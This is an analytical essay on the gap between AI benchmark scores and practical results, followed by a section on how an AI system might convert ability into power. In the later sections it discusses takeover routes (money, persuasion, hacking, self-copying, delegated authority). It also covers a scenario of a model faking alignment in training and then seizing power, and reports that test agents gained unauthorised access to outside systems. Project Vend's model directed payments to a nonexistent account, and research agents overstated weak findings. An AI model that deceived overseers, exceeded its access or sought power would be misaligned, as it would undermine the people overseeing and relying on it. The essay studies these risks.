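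### Machines that start with human culture

Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, so the models start closer to the Yandruwandha's position than to Burke's. This weakens some critics' reassuring argument that, because the history of culture shows a brain by itself does little, a better artificial brain would do little too. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that even if somebody had had the computing power and code to train such a model in 1950, it might not have been able to do much without the internet to learn from. If culture made humans powerful, then systems that can absorb it quickly have one of the main ingredients of that power.

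Machines can also be numerous. A human expert takes 20 or 30 years to raise and train, and most of her skill is lost when she dies. A developer with enough hardware can copy a trained system in minutes, along with everything it has learned. If machines in the model above gained 1% in each round of learning, as the human group did in each generation, but a round took a month instead of 25 years, they would complete 1,000 rounds in about 83 years instead of 25,000. Slow experiments would hold them back, as they do human researchers, but the comparison shows that a group can pull far ahead without crossing any new threshold.

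The growth rate may not stay constant, though. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on Intel, which for decades used its own chips to design better ones. Intel improved itself in much the way people expect AI to, yet its growth slowed as it got larger.

Inheriting human culture gives an AI no advantage over people who have the same culture. Unlike chimpanzees, which cannot read our books, people can read what an AI system writes and use other AI systems to check it. The inheritance is also incomplete. Text leaves out much of the manual skill of laboratory workers, and it would have left out the right way to prepare nardoo if nobody had written it down. A thousand copies of one system may also share a blind spot, in which case they would discover less than a thousand different people of the same ability.

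Above all, culture includes tools and machines as well as knowledge. Vinding asks elsewhere what would happen if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. Many machines already reach 15 to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so nobody could double their efficiency more than once or twice. People could build more machines, but that takes energy and time. Vinding infers that a sudden leap by a single AI is unlikely, and human history supports him, because humans took a very long time to turn their intelligence into dominance over other animals.

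The historical record is less reassuring about a large population of AI systems. Our ancestors had to invent farms, foundries and governments before they could use them. All of these would already exist when the AI systems arrived, although people would control them.

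## How AI test scores compare with practical results

AI systems now take many of the same tests as people, and researchers have begun to check whether high scores lead to practical results. The scores have risen very quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ranks them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR lowered some recent figures by up to 20% in March 2026, but by May its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the most that METR's tasks can measure.

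### What a time horizon measures

These figures are 50% time horizons. METR times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 16 hours means the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert 16 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of the experts' times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. That amounts to

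chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^k)

where t is the time an expert needs for the task, T is the model's 50% horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% gives t = T / 4^(1/k), so a gently sloping curve puts the 80% horizon far below the 50% one. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, on an older set of tasks, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers make k about 0.58, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third.

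| Success rate required | Longest task, in expert time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The rows for 90% and 99% are extrapolated from the curve, and the 7-second figure is unreliable because a few faulty test questions could produce it. But the rows show why an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time may get much less from a model than its headline figure suggests.

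If the model failed at a constant rate per minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. The real figure is much lower because length is only part of what makes a task hard for the model, which fails at some tasks that take people minutes and completes others that take them many hours.

The type of task matters even more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, as METR (2026) noted in a later list of the measure's limitations.

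### From written code to software that people use

Programmers save their changes in small bundles called commits. A pull request asks colleagues to review a set of changes and merge it into the main program, and a release is a packaged version for users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through these stages. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI undetected.

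| Measure | After adopting all three generations of AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The increase gets smaller at every stage. Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether people take time to discover new software.

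They attribute the shrinkage to human work that AI had not sped up, such as reviewing code and preparing launches. Their estimate of how easily AI output can replace human effort corresponds to a θ of −3 in Jones's weak-link model, a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law (θ = −1). If a stage depends equally on AI's code and on human effort, unlimited code would raise its output by only 26% at θ = −3, compared with 100% under Amdahl's law.

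The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so part of the increase may reflect how busy or keen they were. The data on individual developers end in December 2025, and the figures for releases cover only developers who had published releases before. They do not measure software that companies build for their own use.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one such company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month,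 and estimated that AI use was associated with 1.46 times as many pull requests.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But pull requests are in the middle of Demirer and colleagues' table, where the increases are still large. They acknowledge that they did not measure the value of the added code.

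### Two research papers

Software developers using AI still decide what to build. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could manage a whole research project. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, a computing budget and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

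The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed approaches much like the authors' own. But they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

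Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. The graders had also spent months on questions that the agents had days to answer, so a human newcomer might have failed too. Lack of time can't fully explain the failures, though, because both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, spent less than half of their credit and stopped with hours to spare. The agents had asked other AI programs to review their drafts, and these programs found many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

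Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, has some of the same trouble. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's blog post on the model's safety report, quotes Anthropic as finding "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a test on biological research. These included a habit of overestimating how original a small variation was. The post also cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Both findings can be true, because human researchers there can supply the judgment and leave much of the engineering to the model.

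### Freelance jobs, a shop and robots

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on jobs that clients paid freelancers to do, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. It consists of 240 projects worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

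The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that rise came from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work before it was handed in. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in the ranking of 10 November 2026, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The next best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 21.3% and 20.8%, so the record depends on a single model.

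Agents did best at audio, images and reports, and at finding and sorting data. They had the most trouble with projects in which many files must fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side. GPT-5.5 once submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

An agent running a business must keep good judgment for weeks while people try to take advantage of it. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to staff who talked it into them, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and the shop lost money. Newer models mostly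 made a profit in a second phase later that year, helped by better record-keeping tools and fixed procedures for checking prices. However, when *Wall Street Journal* journalists got a similar machine, they persuaded the AI running it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench. In the original test, in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a human who tried it once. In its worst run, the model lost money. A later version simulates a full year. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 on it in February 2026, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

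AI has been weakest at controlling robots. METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. In October 2025 Andon Labs had language models steer a robot vacuum cleaner around an office to deliver butter, and the best completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people. There are signs of improvement. In an announcement that thezvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 can make robots unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube without specific training. Anthropic also says it beat most AI systems built for robots on RoboDojo, a test with two robot arms. But RoboDojo is a simulation, and a video of successes does not show how often the robots fail.

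### Large jobs that AI agents have finished

Other results go the opposite way. One engineer had AI agents port Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The agents ported its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, while a team working by hand would presumably need many months. According to Anthropic's account in TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, Fable 5.2 had more than 1,000 agents write, test and review a prototype operating system over eight days, and the system started up and worked. Anthropic also says the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

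Anthropic owns Bun and sells the models, so it had a strong incentive to choose examples that went well. The examples are still evidence that AI can do well on more than short tests.

These jobs were manageable because their goals were unusually clear and software could check the results. In a port, the old program already defines what the new one has to do, and tests written for the old program can check the new one within minutes, so agents can make and correct thousands of mistakes without asking anybody. A proof checker gives the same kind of feedback on each step of a proof. None of these jobs required anyone to handle materials, wait for an experiment or win over a customer. The two NeurIPS projects had no physical steps either, but the agents failed at deciding whether the research was any good, which no automatic check could score.

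### Strange intelligence

A model that can port half a million lines of code but cannot reliably make coffee is hard to place on a scale from stupid to clever. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no such scale. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by the achievement of goals, but they think any way of combining the many kinds of goal and environment into one score would involve arbitrary weights. Because AI has a different structure and history from humans, they expect its abilities to depart from the familiar human pattern, combining superhuman skill at some tasks with failures that few people would make, sometimes within the same task.

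One bizarre mistake does not show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. Nor does a high score on an IQ test show that a machine has broad abilities. IQ scores indicate broad ability in people because those who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, but we cannot assume this is true of machines.

This explains why we should expect a gap between scores and results, and it applies equally to enthusiasts who cite mathematics problems and critics who cite a fake bathroom. It does not establish how large the gap is or whether it will last. An AI's abilities can be uneven and still all improve at once, and Fable 5.2 appears to be better than its predecessors at both freelance work and robotics. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their minds are built differently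 from AI. They may be right, but those advantages need not matter commercially or in a conflict.

Uneven ability can hold a system back or make no difference, depending on the job. Poor judgment about what is worth doing ruins a research project, however good the engineering, while porting software requires hardly any such judgment.

### Which parts of the gap are closing

The difference between scores and results has several causes, and better models address only some of them.

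Some tests are unlike work because they give the model a clear question and all the material it needs, and a computer can mark the answer. The Remote Labor Index is closer to real jobs, and its rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is the best evidence that this part of the gap is shrinking fast for work done entirely on a computer. The index still leaves out talking to clients and projects that last for months. Brand and Burnham reviewed it and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), and warned that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole digital profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

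AI systems are also becoming more reliable over long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. Automatic checks help too, as they did in the Bun port. Progress is less clear where a system has to judge its own work. The fifty-step calculation assumed that a worker who notices a failure can fix it, but the research agents received accurate criticism and could not use it.

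AI systems often lack context, meaning the unwritten knowledge of why a program or a business works as it does, and there is less evidence that they are overcoming this. In the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in code projects begun since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The difference may arise because older code contains many decisions that nobody wrote down, or because it uses older technology. The researchers could not separate the two explanations. In a randomised trial in 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools when working on projects they already knew well, but those tools are now out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. Beginners using AI in a biology laboratory also struggled with knowledge that is hard to put into writing.

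Human review is slow, and companies are responding mainly by doing less of it. At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers also approved more of the pull requests without a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, where humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI but fewer than 30% of those from people running fleets of agents.

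So far this has not caused an obvious drop in quality. Developers at the company did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, although that measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. However, automated review may overrate the newest systems the most, because their mistakes are the hardest to spot. The Remote Labor Index adjusted an AI judge until it agreed with human evaluators about older models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human evaluators.

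Adoption takes time even where the tools work. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) first estimated that developers were using coding agents in 16% to 23% of GitHub projects. Its updated version put the share at 22% to 29% in February 2026. Users also need practice. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12% after they started using AI, and most of the gain came over the following months.

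The wider economy is further behind. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks twelve signs that AI is transforming the American economy. In May 2026, seven of them showed no evidence of it. These indicators are a poor guide to what the systems can do, because a company gets no benefit from a capable tool it has not bought. An AI system acting for itself would not need customers to adopt it, but it would still need access to computers, money and people.

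## How an AI system could turn ability into power

An AI system acting for itself would need computers, money and people, and some critics doubt that it could get enough of them by thinking well. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The review accepts that people may soon build superhuman AI, and that nobody knows how to design such a system to follow instructions reliably. It disputes that the system would then become powerful enough to kill everyone.

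### Power as a range of outcomes

So far, "power" has meant the range of outcomes an agent could bring about if it chose to. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defines this idea precisely in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He represents an agent's situation as a tree that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, with an outcome at the end of each path. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power, on his definition, when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

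Under Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. A stricter definition requires it to extend the range of lotteries in every direction, as more money roughly does, because money helps with nearly any goal. Tarsney then asks which position an agent would choose if its goals were unknown. He draws its preferences at random, without favouring any outcome, and assumes that it always picks the option with the best expected result by its own standards. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose greater power in the simple sense, and will choose greater power in the strict sense with probability 1. Two looser definitions, which can also compare positions that affect different outcomes, give weaker results.

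Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict which one an agent with unknown goals would probably choose. Suppose four candidates want a job, and a committee member can have either a veto or a recommendation. The veto lets her exclude one candidate, leaving the other three with equal chances. The recommendation raises one candidate's chance to a half and leaves the others with a sixth each.

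| What she wants | Her chance of getting it with the veto | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone except one candidate | 100% | 83% |
| One particular candidate | 33% | 50% |

Neither position is simply the more powerful one, so we can't predict her choice without knowing what she wants.

The theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome could get almost anything it wanted. Tarsney thinks the theory may predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get close to having all of it. This limits its use for the AI-risk inference, because it describes what an agent would choose if great power were within reach but cannot show that it would be. Tarsney also does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones, or that one agent's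 power always comes at another's expense. Several friends can each have absolute power over a pizza, for example, if they would all accept any topping that one of them suggested.

He does not mention intelligence in his definitions. An agent can gain options from information, because it can adapt its actions to what it learns, but it can also gain them from an inheritance or a promotion.

### The missing puzzle

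Sceptics on internet forums sometimes ask what puzzle someone could solve to become dictator of a rich democracy. They argue that a person of unlimited intelligence could write the best possible speeches and still fail to persuade people to give up their freedom. On this view, intelligence changes the world only when people already have the will, money and labour to do something and lack only the idea. If an engineer invented cheap fusion power in a country that depended on selling gas, its rulers might suppress the invention.

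The Understanding AI review makes a similar argument from the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Their governments owned the uranium plants and the listening stations, so less brilliant leaders stayed in charge. In 1952 the British state even prosecuted Turing for homosexuality. However, these men wanted the Allies to win and were not trying to take over, so their careers are weak evidence about what a clever person seeking power could do.

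The challenge is fair, and no single puzzle seems to meet it. But dictators have usually risen through a series of ordinary steps, such as raising money, building a party and winning over officers, and a better planner might succeed at each step more often. Taking power this way therefore looks possible in principle, though it would still require a long run of successes against people trying to prevent them.

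In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways an AI could act in the world. It could get people to help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. It could also do anything a remote worker or hacker can do online, and it could control robots. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. These bosses show that someone can wield power without being physically present, but most had built their organisations before they went to prison, and an AI without followers would have to build one first.

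### Money

To get rich, an AI needs something to sell, somebody to buy it and a way to keep the money. People already pay for text and code that AI systems produce, but the payment goes to the company that runs the system. Machines cannot legally own property, so the system would need a person or company to hold its money, and the holder might keep it. Banks can also freeze accounts whose owners they cannot identify.

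Buyers and suppliers may cheat an AI, as customers did when they talked AI shopkeepers into giving away stock. Large purchases also attract attention. A reader of the Understanding AI review asks whether an AI that needed another 100 gigawatts of electricity would have to spend ten years on planning and licensing, as human developers do. Small payments are harder to block, because a freelancer may accept a job without learning who the client is. An AI could therefore pay for a few services more easily than it could buy control of an economy.

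### Persuasion

An AI system could use persuasion to win over people whom money would not sway. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to raise the rating, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of a control group who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

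| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. Coaching reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, when each group is compared with the AI in its own experiment.

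The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. The AI's lead therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can supply, rather than from a deeper understanding of people. This is still a practical advantage, because AI systems don't normally have these limits outside experiments.

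In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers again surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, mostly about ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of about 50 people, found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still present after two weeks, but two weeks is too short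 to count against a decline over ten months.

These results are a long way from lasting control. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers about policies, and a donation of up to £1 costs little. In ordinary life people can ignore the message, platforms can demand proof of identity, and rivals can use persuasive AI systems of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies building these systems can decide which positions the systems argue for, so much of the power may go to the companies.

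Fourteen-minute conversations with ten million voters would take about 2.3 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,300 canvassers. Copies of an AI system could easily do this work, removing the need for so many canvassers, but each voter would still have to spend 14 minutes talking.

However, an AI that wanted power might need just one administrator to approve a request, rather than ten million people. It would not matter if he regretted it a month later, just as the donors did not get their money back when they changed their minds.

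People may also take a system's side without being asked. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored access for paying customers. The protests only delayed the model's removal, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a smart AI could achieve if it deliberately built a following.

### Computer systems and copies

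An AI that broke into computers could avoid some of the people who might refuse its requests. It would need a connection, enough skill and a weakness in somebody's defences, and it would have to stay unnoticed long enough to reach something important. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents they were testing gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in 2026. But access to an organisation's computers is far from control of the organisation. Its staff can disconnect machines and restore lost data, and they can use AI to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

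The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people would lose control of an AI system only if it had the necessary abilities and also tended to use them against people's intentions. It adds that someone might direct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believed AI should be free of restrictions.

A system that could copy itself would face humanity as many agents rather than one. In a debate among readers of The Argument, one imagines millions of digital Einsteins thinking millions of times faster than people. Another points to the real Einstein's record in politics, and doubts that a million of him in a data centre would have more control over the world than the American government. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 helped start the American atomic programme, but the army refused him clearance to work on it. His case is a good reason not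 to equate genius with authority. But some copies of a versatile system could do work other than physics, such as negotiating contracts or organising supporters.

Copies need chips and electricity, however, and whoever owns the data centre can see how much of both they use. The copies must also keep cooperating when they have different tasks and information. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. These few companies could therefore shut down much of this use at once, but a fault in one model could also cause failures at many businesses at the same time.

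### Authority that people hand over

People may give a useful AI system authority, so it may not have to take any. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes a rapid takeover, in which AI destroys humanity with some overwhelming ability, from a gradual one, in which it accumulates resources and influence. In the gradual version, AI systems need only work well enough that employers and governments keep giving them more decisions to make.

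Suppose a hospital lets software set drug doses. At first, pharmacists check every dose. Later they check one in ten, and eventually the hospital stops hiring people who could do the job without the software. At every stage the managers could in principle return to the old system, but doing so gets more expensive each year. The same could happen in a bank or an army.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not leave people permanently without power, because they may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the rules. The danger comes when they can no longer realistically do any of these. The people who delegate can therefore block this route better than anyone, as long as they keep the skills and alternatives they would need to stop delegating. Competition may discourage them from maintaining these.

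A system with goals of its own might also behave well to gain trust. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which a model pretends during training to share its developers' aims so that they deploy it, and later seizes power. The model would have to keep up the pretence through every test, including those designed to expose it, whereas a system that gradually acquires authority by being useful does not need to deceive anybody.

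Deployment can also give an AI system the means to act physically. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies might put their systems in charge of fleets of robots. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* points out that people already drive vehicles, run factories and perform surgery remotely, and argues that a generally capable AI with suitable equipment could do the same. Today's robots are still clumsy, and someone has to provide the equipment, but a company might do so simply to save on wages.

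People may cooperate with an AI system because it is useful to them. This is the best answer to sceptics who say that power consists of other people's cooperation, as Patel does when he stresses authority and trust. The answer holds even if they are right about power.

### Friction, rivals and repairs

All these routes depend on other people, who are hard to manage. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the many difficulties that make war harder in practice than on paper. Adam Elkus argues in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that in stories of AI takeover, only the humans suffer from friction, while the machine's plans always work.

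Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it with a few advisers and depended on informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. He controlled a large state and still misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight. Elkus adds that people constantly outwit automated systems. Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to trigger higher fares, and fraudsters generate fake clicks and users that advertisers' software counts as real. An AI that learned about people from such data would learn many falsehoods.

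Elkus accepts that none of this decisively refutes the scenarios. His argument is convincing against a machine that predicts everyone perfectly, but to win a contest, an AI only has to cope with friction better than its opponents do. Defenders also get bad information and ignore good advice. An AI could get some of its reports from copies of itself, which might spare it the flattery that misled Putin. It would still depend on people for whatever its copies could not observe.

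An AI system would also face organisations rather than individuals. In Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl calls corporations, democracies and religions existing forms of superintelligence, since they can do things that none of their members could do alone. The Understanding AI review notes that a rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. It contrasts this with chess, where a small difference in skill can decide the game because the players begin with equal pieces.

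These organisations can use AI as well. Anyone can match a chess program by running another copy and playing the moves it recommends. The question in the review is therefore whether the best AI would become much smarter than humans advised by the second-best. This reply is strong if rival systems stay close in ability, as the review predicts, but weaker if those systems all come from similar training and share the same unwanted goals, or if officials act too slowly on the advice they get.

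An AI also needs people to keep its hardware running. A reader of Understanding AI observes that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables. This is a serious obstacle to getting rid of people, but a much smaller one to having power over them. Electricians repair lines without asking who uses the electricity, so they could keep an AI running without being loyal to it. Workers could use the AI's dependence against it only if they realised what was happening and stopped work together.

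Another reader doubts that people are a safe barrier between software and the physical world, and mentions conspiracy theories and religions that have moved large numbers of people to act. A third replies that such movements consist mostly of sincere believers who enjoy belonging to them, and wonders whether software could start one from nothing. In the best example Yudkowsky and Soares offer, hundreds of people turned up for a nonexistent Halloween parade after a language model produced a false announcement. The crowd wanted to see a parade, so the incident shows that AI can easily mislead people, but not that it can make them act against their interests.

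### Harming and ruling

One of The Argument's readers cites the mosquito that carries malaria as evidence that intelligence does not bring control. Humans would like to eradicate it but have not managed to. The example also shows that it takes little intelligence to do harm. Mosquitoes do not make plans or rule anyone, yet the malaria they spread still kills about 600,000 people a year.

What an AI system would need depends on the kind of catastrophe.

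| Outcome | What it would take |
|---|---|
| A severe disaster from which people recover | One harmful action or error in a place from which the damage spreads |
| Lasting rule over people | Their continued obedience, or control of things they cannot do without |
| Human extinction | Harm that reaches everyone and prevents any group from recovering |
| AI surviving without people | Mines, power stations, factories and repairs that need no human workers |

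A plan spoiled by friction can still do harm. The Russian invasion of Ukraine did not achieve its original aim, but it killed very large numbers of people. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that extinction is much harder to cause than a disaster, because people live in many places and conditions, and some would probably adapt even if governments collapsed. Evidence that AI could do great damage is therefore not enough to show that it could kill everyone.

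AI's dependence on human workers, which Richards and colleagues find reassuring, does not protect people from a system that makes a mistake, follows a human attacker's instructions, or pursues a goal that does not require it to survive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also points out that control is not always zero-sum, so several parties can lose it at the same time without anyone gaining it. If trading programs or power grids interact in ways nobody intended, their owners may be unable to stop the damage even though no machine has taken charge.

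A moderately capable system in a critical role can be more dangerous than a brilliant one that is isolated. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Historians disagree about how close this came to causing a war. The system was not intelligent by any ordinary standard, but its errors mattered because its role was to warn of a nuclear attack. Petrov doubted the report partly because the system was new and he did not fully trust it. He might have been slower to doubt a more intelligent system that had been right for years.
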